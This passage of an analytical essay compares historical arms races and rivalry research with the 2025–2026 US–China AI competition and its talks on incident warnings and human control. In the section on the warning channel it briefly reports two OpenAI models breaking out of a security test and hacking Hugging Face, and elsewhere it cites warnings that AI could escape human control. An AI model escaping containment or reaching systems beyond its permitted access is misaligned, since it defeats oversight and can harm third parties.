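The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump refused. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If there was such a deal, nothing came of it. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have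 Started ‘Yesterday’*).

### Did inspection need trust?

Inspection did not require much trust at the start. Bush's advisers still doubted Gorbachev in the spring of 1989, after American teams had made well over a hundred inspections. But they could accept the inspectors' evidence that the missiles were being eliminated without believing anything about Soviet intentions.

Inspectors on the two sides came to trust each other. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, spoke years later of his lasting respect for the Soviet officers he had worked with, and the Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the work led to marriages. This trust probably helped in disputes like the one over CargoScan, but there is little sign that it spread to the two governments. New START inspections continued for nine years while relations steadily worsened,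 including after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

Inspection could survive a good deal of hostility as long as both governments wanted the limits. In 1990 the Soviet Union wanted a larger treaty, so it gave way within weeks in a dispute over an X-ray machine. In 2023 Russia cared more about the war in Ukraine than about the limits, and no procedure in the treaty could have made up for that.

### Two-party rules for three countries

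Nothing had replaced New START's inspections by December 2026. American officials most often cite China as the obstacle. China never belonged to any of these treaties and has more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Billingslea expects China to have at least 1,500 by 2035, about as many as New START let the United States and Russia each deploy, and estimates that it has around 400 missile silos.

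New START set equal limits for the United States and Russia, and equal limits are hard to extend to a third country. Suppose the United States decided it needed as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insisted on matching the United States. Both could be satisfied only if China had none. American policy does not go that far, but Billingslea and others already want a larger force because they fear having to deter Russia and China at the same time. Britain had a similar problem in 1920 with the American and Japanese fleets.

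Inspection would also be riskier for China than for the United States or Russia, because it has fewer weapons and so more to lose if a rival learns where they are or which silos are empty. Khrushchev was in this position in 1961, when satellites exposed how few missiles he had. An equal limit might not appeal to China either, unless it was low enough to force deep cuts on the other two or high enough to let China keep building.

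For now, specialists are suggesting much smaller steps. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) describes unofficial talks in July 2025 at which participants proposed that the two countries warn each other of missile launches. Chinese participants said their arsenal was still too small to deter an attack, and they worried about Golden Dome.

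On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They set no limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi's statement before the meeting omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump had told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000.

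## What statistical research says about how races and rivalries end

Each arms race that wound down has several possible explanations for why it ended. Chile and Argentina ran out of credit while a British arbitrator was settling their border, and Gorbachev changed his mind about the West while the Soviet economy was failing. A single case rarely shows which cause mattered most, so political scientists have compared many. They have learned a fair amount about whether arms races lead to war and what ends rivalries, but have hardly studied what ends arms races.

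### Thirteen races

Much of this research goes back to a list of thirteen arms races that Huntington drew up in 1958. He dated the races but did not systematically classify how they ended. The editor of the 1987 reprint added those classifications, following Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others.

| Ending | Races | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| War | France–Germany on land, 1911–14 and 1934–39; Soviet Union–Germany on land, 1934–41; Germany–Britain in the air, 1934–39; United States–Japan at sea, 1934–41 | 5.4 years |
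| Arms control | Argentina–Chile, 1890–1902; Britain–United States, 1916–30; Japan–United States, 1916–22 (all at sea) | 10.7 years |
| Petered out | Britain–France at sea, 1840–66; France–Germany on land, 1874–94; Britain against France and Russia at sea, 1884–1904; Britain–Germany at sea, 1898–1912 | 20 years |
| Unfinished in 1987 | Soviet Union–United States, nuclear, from 1946 | – |

These averages come from Huntington's dates. The reprint gives 5, 10 and 20 years, and mentions five races that petered out, although its table lists only four.

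The averages seem to support Huntington's view that a race becomes less likely to end in war the longer it lasts. He thought a race was especially dangerous when the challenged state first responds, and again when the challenger has caught up and sees its rival making a frantic effort to recover the lead.

But the averages could look like this even if races never became safer. Suppose every race has a 5% chance of turning into war each year, and any race still going after 20 years ends peacefully. About 64% of races would end in war, after nine years on average, and the rest would last 20. The peaceful races would be more than twice as long, even though the yearly risk of war stayed the same throughout. War can end a race at any time, while governments may take many years to run out of money or change their minds.

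The five races that ended in war also led to only two wars. Four of them began in 1934 and ended in the Second World War, and Germany took part in three of those. With so few cases, a single judgement about when and how a race ended can change the result. Counting the Anglo-German race as ending in war in 1914, instead of petering out in 1912, raises the average length of races that ended in war from about 5 years to 7. Counting the Soviet–American race as lasting until 1991 and ending through arms control raises the average for races that ended that way from about 11 years to 19.

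Huntington also thought races in new kinds of weapons were safer than races to build more of the same kind. A new weapon makes older stocks less useful, which gives the weaker side a fresh start, as HMS *Dreadnought* did for Germany. By the reprint's labels, four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, compared with one of the six in which technology also changed. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four, so this is weak evidence.

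### Whether races lead to war

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined whether an arms race had preceded each of 99 serious disputes between great powers. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with a race, but in only 3 of the 71 without one. To measure a race, he fitted a curve to each country's military spending before the dispute, calculated the spending's growth rate, and multiplied the two countries' rates.

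Critics objected to almost every step of Wallace's method. He multiplied the two countries' rates of spending growth, so one country could produce a high score almost alone. If one country's spending grows by 40% and the other's by 3%, they score 120, while two countries that each grow by 10% score only 100. Wallace never published his scores, and other researchers could not reproduce them. He also counted each pair of opponents in the world wars as a separate case, so those two wars supplied most of his evidence. One of these cases was the Soviet Union's war with Japan in 1945, which began when the Second World War was almost over.

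Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with a stricter measure, which required both countries to be increasing their military spending quickly. The link he found was much weaker and could easily have been due to chance. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried different combinations of race measures and dispute lists and found a positive, statistically significant link with war in every one. Leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference.

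| Data | War after a race or build-up | War without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace's, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl's, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| One of Sample's tests, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Newer data on rival states only | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

Diehl's result is weak evidence that races are harmless, because he had only 13 disputes with a race. His figures are compatible with a race multiplying the risk of war by anything from about 0.6 to 6, so they do not contradict Sample's. Wallace's ratio is the outlier. In Sample's data, almost three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without war. But she also found that many of the countries Wallace and Diehl had recorded as avoiding war after a race were fighting each other within five years.

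In later tests, Sample found the link in disputes before 1945 but not in those after it. Nuclear weapons may well explain the difference, but great powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that any link would be hard to detect.

A link between arms races and war would not prove that races cause wars, since two governments that expect to fight will both arm beforehand. In a reply to Sample, *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) argued that researchers needed a better theory, and tests that could tell whether the relationship was direct, indirect or spurious. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl tried to separate the effect of a race from that of the rivalry around it. They found that races occurred mostly between established rivals, and that a race raised the risk of war mainly in the later stages of a rivalry. This fits poorly with Huntington's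 idea that danger fades with time, although a race that occurs late in a rivalry may itself be new.

The newer data in the last row of the table partly address the objection, because they compare rivals only with other rivals. War was still 2.6 times as common after both sides had built up their forces. However, the measure of a build-up is provisional, and some rivalries are much more hostile than others.

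All of these tests start from a dispute, so they leave out any race that never produced one. They can help a government judge how dangerous a race is, but not how to stop it.

### What ends a rivalry

Researchers have studied how rivalries end much more closely than how arms races end. Rivals account for about two-thirds of all disputes and wars between states, according to figures quoted in *Perceptions of Rivalry*. Researchers often estimate a rivalry's hazard, the chance that it will end this year given that it has lasted until now. This avoids the problem with Huntington's averages, because a rivalry that is still going provides evidence for every year it has survived.

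A common version, the Weibull model, can be written as

h(t) = λp(λt)ᵖ⁻¹ × eᵇˣ

Here t is the age of the rivalry and λ sets the general pace at which rivalries end. A rivalry becomes more likely to end as it gets older if p is above 1, and less likely if p is below 1. The variable x represents a condition, for example 1 if the two countries have settled their border and 0 if they have not. Settling the border multiplies the hazard by eᵇ. If the hazard rises from 2% to 4% a year, the chance that the rivalry ends within 20 years rises from 33% to 56%.

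Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl argued in 1995 that rivalries rarely end without a political shock, such as a world war, a rapid shift in power, or a civil war in one of the countries. Most of the endings they studied followed a shock, but shocks are common. If the ten years after each shock cover 70% of the period under study, about 70% of rivalries would end in those years even if shocks had no effect. Many rivalries also survive several shocks, so a shock doesn't reliably predict when a rivalry will end.

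Bennett (1996), in *Security, Bargaining, and the End of Interstate Rivalry*, looked instead at when both governments would be willing to accept a settlement at the same time. He counted a rivalry as over only when the two sides had settled their main differences and stopped threatening each other with force. Using rivalries from 1816 to 1988, he found that they were more likely to end when there was an outside military threat or when the issues at stake mattered less. Britain's settlements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, while Germany was building its fleet, fit the finding about outside threats. Neither the balance of power between the rivals nor fighting a war affected how long a rivalry lasted.

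Two years later, in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, Bennett tested shocks, security and domestic politics together on 63 rivalries. According to *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End* (Cox, 2010), a change of political system was one of the best predictors that a rivalry would end. Other research by Bennett found that the effect was strongest when the change left both countries democratic.

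It is less clear that democracy causes the peace. In *The Rivalry Approach to the Democratic Peace*, Diehl and Goertz consider the opposite possibility, that a long external threat helps governments concentrate power and that its end makes democracy easier. A race can also end without a change of political system. The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when it signed the INF Treaty, and Chile and Argentina ended their race in 1902 without having changed their systems of government.

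### Settled borders

Owsiak and Rider (2013), in *Clearing the Hurdle*, studied rivalries from 1816 to 2001 and found that they ended sooner once the two countries had signed a border agreement. The rivalries that continued afterwards had fewer, shorter and less severe conflicts. This matches what happened between Chile and Argentina after 1902.

The explanation is a commitment problem. Some land makes its owner stronger because it contains a mountain pass, a port or valuable resources. A country that gives up such land has to trust that its rival will not use the extra strength to demand more. As Beard explains in a review of Rider and Owsiak's later book, this makes governments reluctant to give up the land even when both countries would gain from a settlement.

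Rider and Owsiak (2021), in *A Theory of Borders and Rivalry Termination*, argue that rivals can overcome this problem without a war by building up their power during the rivalry until neither would gain much from reopening an agreement. On this view, an arms race might sometimes make a settlement easier to reach, which is nearly the opposite of what the spiral model predicts.

The method of settlement matters too. Rider and Owsiak (2021) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of Borders and Rivalry Termination* that negotiation and mediation generally helped, except where the land was a source of power. Legal methods such as arbitration generally helped whether or not it was. A government may find it easier to accept a loss ordered by a judge than to concede it to a rival.

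It is uncertain how much a border agreement does by itself to end a rivalry. Owsiak and Rider treat a signed agreement as evidence that two states have already solved their commitment problem, in which case the same change could produce both the agreement and the end of the rivalry. Pressing two hostile governments to sign would then achieve less than the statistics suggest. The finding also offers little help to rivals that don't share a land border. Britain and Germany, the United States and Japan, and the United States and the Soviet Union all had arms races without sharing one.

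### Changed expectations

Explanations based on shocks and border agreements leave out how a government comes to see its rival differently. Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly (2013), in *How Rivalries End*, developed a theory from cases that range from Egypt and Israel to the two Koreas. In their account, a shock makes leaders doubt their old policy and revise what they expect from the rival. For the new relationship to last, the rival then has to reciprocate and both sides have to reinforce it with further steps.

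This helps explain why most shocks don't end a race or rivalry. If each of these four steps had a 60% chance of success (an invented figure), all four would succeed only 13% of the time. Gorbachev's case nearly failed at the third step, when the new Bush administration spent months in 1989 deciding whether to believe him.

It is easier to find examples that fit the theory than to test it, because almost any government has suffered something that could count as a shock. In Gorbachev's case, a historian could point to the failing economy, the change of leader or Chernobyl. Without a rule for identifying shocks in advance, the theory fits past cases better than it predicts new ones.

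Cox made a stricter comparison by pairing rivalries that ended with similar ones that continued. In his pairs, Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979 but Syria did not, and Peru settled with Chile in 1929 but not with Ecuador. He argues that a rivalry ends only after a government has failed badly both at home and abroad, because this discredits its hawks and lets leaders who want a settlement take over policy. If the government fails only at home or only abroad, the hawks stay strong enough to resist a settlement.

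After Egypt lost the 1967 war with Israel, President Gamal Abdel Nasser removed many hardliners from his government. Israel did not respond until after the 1973 war. It won that war, but the war shook its confidence and came at the start of several years of economic trouble. Syria's policy also became more moderate after Hafiz al-Asad defeated a more radical rival in the years following 1967, but Syria and Israel still could not agree on peace terms. Cox therefore considers failure at home and abroad necessary but not sufficient for a rivalry to end.

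Four cases are too few to show that any condition is necessary. The Soviet Union in the 1980s fits, with its stagnant economy and a war in Afghanistan it could not win. The Washington treaty of 1922 fits less well, because the United States had just won a war and was the richest country in the world. But the treaty ended an arms race without ending the rivalry between the United States and Japan, so it may need a different explanation.

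### Researchers disagree on what counts as a rivalry

Findings on how rivalries end depend heavily on which rivalries a researcher includes. Cox reports that Michael Colaresi, Karen Rasler and William Thompson compared six datasets. The largest had 290 rivalries, but only 23 appeared in all six. Other ways of counting give as few as 34 rivalries in total.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether to define rivalry by military disputes or by perceived threat. Some require a certain number of disputes within a certain period, while Colaresi and his co-authors ask whether each government saw the other as a threat. The United States and Haiti are rivals in the largest dataset because American forces repeatedly intervened there, but not in the one based on perceptions, because no American government saw Haiti as a threat. Even Peru and Chile, who fought a major war and quarrelled over its results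 for more than forty years, appear in only four of the six datasets.

Cox warns that many of the variables are extremely sensitive to how they are coded, and that choosing a different time frame can lead to the opposite conclusion. An effect of outside threats or regime change is therefore more credible if it appears in several datasets.

Dating the end of a rivalry is another problem. Researchers who identify rivalries by counting disputes usually treat one as over when enough years have passed without a dispute, even if the two sides avoid disputes only because each fears the other's army. This can also make the reasoning partly circular. If a border agreement reduces disputes, it will appear by this definition to end rivalries, even where hostility remains. Bennett's definition is better in this respect because it also requires the two sides to settle their differences, though someone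 still has to judge whether they have.

Few of these cases involve nuclear weapons, including only one of the thirteen races on Huntington's list. Any statistical pattern from before 1945 is based on governments that could still hope to win a major war with bearable losses.

### Restraint inside a race

*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compared the Soviet–American nuclear race, which involved decades of negotiation, with the nineteenth-century Anglo-French naval race, which involved none. Its author knew of no earlier study comparing a race with arms control to one without it. The essay tested three explanations for the difference: whether the rivals had a standard for comparing their forces, whether they used intelligence to reduce uncertainty, and whether they connected the race to their wider diplomatic relations. Only the last explained much of it. Britain and France largely kept their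 naval race separate from the rest of their diplomacy, while the superpowers closely linked the two.

With only two cases, many other differences could explain the result just as well, including nuclear weapons and the precedent of the Washington treaty. The essay also explains whether rivals negotiate, not whether they stop racing. The Anglo-French race ended without talks, and the superpowers added thousands of warheads while negotiating. Linking naval limits to wider diplomacy can also help prevent a deal, as it did for Britain and Germany in 1912.

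In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), Downs, Rocke and Siverson compared three ways to slow a race: acting alone, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation. In tacit bargaining, each side holds back as long as the other does, without signing anything. Which can work depends on what each government wants. Game theorists describe three common patterns of preferences, and the table ranks the outcomes in each from one government's point of view.

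| Pattern | Best outcome | Second | Third | Worst | What could slow the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Race alone | Both race | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Only a change in what the government wants |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | A treaty or tacit bargain that each side can check |
| Stag Hunt | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Reassurance that the rival will hold back too |

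A government in a Prisoner's Dilemma will hold back only if it expects its rival to notice cheating and respond soon enough. Let T be the yearly value of racing alone, R of mutual restraint and P of a mutual race. Let w be how much the government values next year compared with this one, and n the number of years before its rival responds. If cheating starts a permanent race, restraint pays when

wⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

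Suppose, for illustration, that T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so the right-hand side is 0.5. A government with a w of 0.8 will hold back if its rival would respond within three years, since 0.8³ is 0.51. It will cheat if the response would take four years, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41. By letting a rival respond sooner, satellites and notice periods can make restraint possible without changing what either government wants.

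Governments do not know for certain which pattern their rival fits, and a rival may misrepresent its preferences. Downs and his co-authors add that intelligence may be poor, that a government may misread a friendly step, and that it may not fully control its own armed forces. When Britain cut its cruiser programme after the Geneva conference of 1927, it misjudged what the United States wanted.

One way to act alone is to build defences instead of offensive weapons. Downs and colleagues show in a footnote that this could slow the race or speed it up. Suppose new defences mean the rival needs 10% more missiles to destroy the same targets. If the rival responds to the higher cost by threatening 10% fewer targets, the number of missiles stays about the same. If it gives up only 5% of its targets, it will need about 4.5% more missiles, and if it gives up 15%, about 6.5% fewer. McNamara's warning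 about missile defence assumed that Soviet leaders would give up almost none of their targets.

Downs and his co-authors took their examples from races that did not end in war, so it is hard to know whether the same strategies failed in races that did. Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one. Hitler renounced it in April 1939, about four months before the two countries went to war.

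## The AI competition: beliefs, leaders and costs, 2025–2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about artificial intelligence, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither promised to build less. Some of the pressures that slowed earlier arms races are present in this one, but they work differently because AI is both a weapon and a product that companies sell.

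### How well the definition fits

The US and Chinese governments both talk as if they were in an arms race. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's current five-year plan tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* She lists military uses of AI including analysing intelligence, recommending targets and steering driverless vehicles.

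Huntington's definition fits less well on the question of who is building, because it concerns two states and private companies train the leading American models. These companies watch each other at least as closely as they watch China. If China gave up, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing. Jerome Wiesner remarked that each superpower was running an arms race with itself, which may describe AI better than it described missiles.

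The United States is also trying to slow China directly by restricting exports of advanced chips. Britain could not have slowed Germany's dreadnought programme by withholding armour plate, because Germany did not need British plate. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, estimated before the Beijing summit of May 2026 that China was eight months behind the United States. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he also expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year.

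So the AI competition includes an arms race, intertwined with a commercial race that has its own causes. Reassurance between the two governments could ease the arms race while the commercial race continued.

### Talks and warnings

Official US-China talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

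In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought a first meeting might settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Chip controls stayed off the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

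Days later the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI". Axios reporter Ben Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

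Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's request that AI stay under human control but no pledge about military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

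| Date | What the governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control any decision to use nuclear weapons | How either could check |
| May 2026 | To begin a new dialogue on AI | Its agenda |
| September 2026 | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and what happens after a warning |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions (American account) | What counts as "major" and as "involvement" |

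None of these agreements caps anything. Lonergan classes the September steps as confidence-building measures because they leave both countries free to develop AI as they like and include no enforcement or verification. The Shenzhen understanding is also a weak signal in Kydd's sense. A hostile government could make the same promise and give up almost nothing, because no outsider can tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just pressed the button.

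The warning channel may be more useful than it looks. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026) described the break-in in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary for the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. If the models had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing could easily have mistaken the accident for an attack, and a quick call might have prevented retaliation. The call would not have slowed the race, though. Washington and Moscow added thousands of warheads after setting up their hotline in 1963.

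### Fear of the technology

In 2026 there are signs that leaders in both countries competing over AI are changing their minds about the technology itself, whereas Gorbachev changed his mind about the Americans.

On 16 November *Qiushi* published an essay on AI governance under the name 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid runaway growth in AI's abilities, they could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

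The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. The section that 求是网 reprinted as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) calls for safety red lines and human control, but suggests starting with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health. It does not ask anyone to slow down. Zhong Yan's July commentary had already said that refusing to develop AI was not an option, and blamed the OpenAI break-in on America's lax approach to safety.

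Trump started out more dismissive, and his remarks have shifted further. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, and he was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By 20 November he was saying that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", though his position had changed so much in ten weeks that it could change back. He had not defined the guardrails, and in Shenzhen he had also opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

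A toy calculation with invented numbers suggests that a shared danger could end an arms race, as a new view of the rival once did, if the danger seems large enough. In this calculation, a government values leading alone at 100, being left behind at 20, and mutual restraint at 50. If both countries race, it has an even chance of leading or trailing, which is worth 60. Each country that races also adds a separate chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

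| Disaster risk from each racer | Race alone | Both race | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 20 | Deadlock |
| 10% | 90 | 49 | 50 | 18 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 60% | 40 | 10 | 50 | 8 | Stag Hunt |
| 70% | 30 | 5 | 50 | 6 | Holds back whatever the rival does |

If there is no danger, the government prefers a race to mutual restraint, so there is nothing to negotiate. Once the risk passes about 9%, it wants a limit but would still cheat if it could. It would rather keep the agreement than race alone only if the risk is above 50%, and it would stop first only if the risk is above two-thirds.

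Zhong Yan quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes human control completely. Split between two racers, that is roughly 5–11% each, a range that includes the 9% threshold. Leaders who believed Hinton might therefore want a treaty, but they would need a way to check compliance.

Fear of AI can also make a race worse, because a technology powerful enough to escape its makers' control is probably powerful enough to be worth having first. If leading alone is worth 200 instead of 100, the risk has to pass 33% before mutual restraint looks better than a race. Gorbachev's new view of the West didn't have this drawback, and it let him cut arms unilaterally. A government that fears AI gains much less from holding back alone, since even a peaceful rival can lose control of its models.

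### Calls to slow down

Many of the warnings in 2026 came from people who build AI. In July more than 1,300 laboratory employees signed a letter urging restraint. By mid-September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called for a slower pace. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported at that time that such warnings were drawing attention in China. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

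Admirals and shipyards mostly resisted naval limits, but AI developers are themselves asking for limits on AI. However, a company loses little by proposing that everyone slow down, at least until the others accept. The proposals also came mainly from the United States. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, collected fourteen American voices on AI risk and concluded that people in China were not writing the same kind of essays. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

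American public opinion has less power over AI than it had over battleships in 1921 or missile defences in 1969. Congress had to fund those programmes every year, so it could stop them by doing nothing. AI companies raise their own money, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop them. Division or distraction in Congress, which used to favour restraint, therefore now makes it easier for the race to continue.

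Much therefore depends on Trump and Xi, who met three times between May and November. Leaders who want an agreement can overrule officials who don't, as Hoover and MacDonald did in 1930. But such progress may end when the leader leaves office. Biden's dialogue lasted one round, and Bush did not inherit Reagan's trust in Gorbachev.

### A weapon that earns money

AI models have paying customers, unlike battleships, which cost money to build and more to run, and earned nothing. McGuire describes AI as fast becoming the largest driver of the world economy, with American and Chinese companies competing for the market.

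In the starting case used earlier for Richardson's equations, each side settled at 50 units of arms. If sales cover a tenth of the cost burden, each settles at 100. If they cover a fifth, the race never settles. Costs stopped the race between Chile and Argentina, but revenue can keep them from stopping an AI race even if AI is unprofitable.

Investors can lose confidence much faster than a parliament can, and a slump in AI spending could still slow the race or gradually end it. But a slump would hit commercial models first, and military programmes with their own budgets might continue.

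Limits also do more harm when civilians use the technology. Japan's civilians lost nothing when it scrapped an old battleship. A cap on AI might delay medicines or raise the price of software, and the companies affected would lobby against it.

### China and arms control

McGuire thinks China would not keep a serious agreement, and he has a strong case. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe that concessions in arms talks helped bring down the Soviet Union. China wants to catch up in AI and treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He recalls that its diplomats complained about chip controls in Geneva. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into agreeing to the hotline and the partial test ban within nine months.

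Soviet leaders distrusted arms control too. They called inspectors spies and dismissed the case against missile defence, but accepted both when it suited them. The Cuban crisis also explains less than McGuire suggests, because the two sides did not cap their missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. That supports his point that a country that is behind will resist a freeze, but it counts against his plan to push China further behind.

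China's complaints about chip controls may be more than a tactic. The *Qiushi* essay blames repeated export controls for eroding trust between the major powers and stalling cooperation on military AI. The United States tightened its controls again on the day the essay appeared, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In 1902 Chile would not limit its navy until Argentina agreed to stay out of its quarrels with Peru and Bolivia, and Beijing may likewise refuse to limit AI unless the chip controls are open to negotiation. American officials have a reason not to negotiate over the controls, since they think these are what keeps China behind.

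Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. The Soviet–American record supports this for inspection and crisis communications, but less strongly for a cap, which both governments have to want.

### Too many uses to cap

Negotiators in 1922 could list every battleship by name, but AI has no obvious unit to count. The same model can repair software or break into it, and better methods can make it more capable without new hardware. Vaynman and Volpe found hardly any limits on technologies that are widely used and hard to tell apart from their civilian versions. Even a well-drafted cap might only move the competition elsewhere, as it moved to cruisers after 1922 and to warheads after 1972. McGuire doubts that the two militaries would forgo AI for anything except the decision to use nuclear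 weapons.

OpenAI's proposal ran into this problem within a week. OpenAI had suggested measuring models by how well they predict text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this measure would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

The best reply is that no treaty has ever capped a whole technology. The Washington treaty left most warships alone, and the ABM Treaty allowed research. An AI agreement could cover only the largest training runs, if monitors could find them, or a short list of forbidden uses. Some activity would escape such a limit, as it did under the naval treaties, but those treaties still held back battleships.

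### Why a leader would stop

A government that expects a decisive advantage has the simplest reason to refuse a limit, because accepting one would mean giving up victory. Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The toy numbers show how strong this objection is. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race instead of 50%, it prefers mutual restraint only when the disaster risk from each racer exceeds 23%. The country behind, with a 20% chance, would accept restraint even if AI were perfectly safe. McGuire wants tighter export controls to extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, so that China comes to want limits. That might work on China, but the longer lead would also give the United States less reason to accept limits.

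However, the leader would need to control the system it built and keep its lead long enough to use it, and its rival would have to refrain from interfering in the meantime. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 but could not turn that monopoly into lasting control. Tirpitz feared that Britain would attack before his fleet was ready, and a Chinese government that expected to become helpless would have a similar reason to sabotage American data centres.

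American leaders do not have to decide yet how likely a decisive advantage is. In a study that Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND recommends that the United States pursue an advantage while also funding now the technology to verify agreements it might want later.

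## Could limits on AI be checked in time?

Satellites could check the missile limits of 1972 because a silo was large, stayed in one place and had no civilian use. A large AI data centre also stays in one place, and it holds thousands of specialised chips and needs a heavy power supply, cooling equipment and fast network links. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, so governments could track those chips from the factory. But satellites cannot find a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and people can copy the file that contains them. Satellites also cannot find a better training method, which may exist only in a few researchers' heads.

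A data centre also has many civilian uses, and nobody can tell from above whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing military work. Daley places computing clusters between missile silos and biology laboratories, the two extremes in Vaynman and Volpe's comparison. Inspectors would also have to watch more than the leading AI laboratories, because the research group Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total.

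### Six layers of checking

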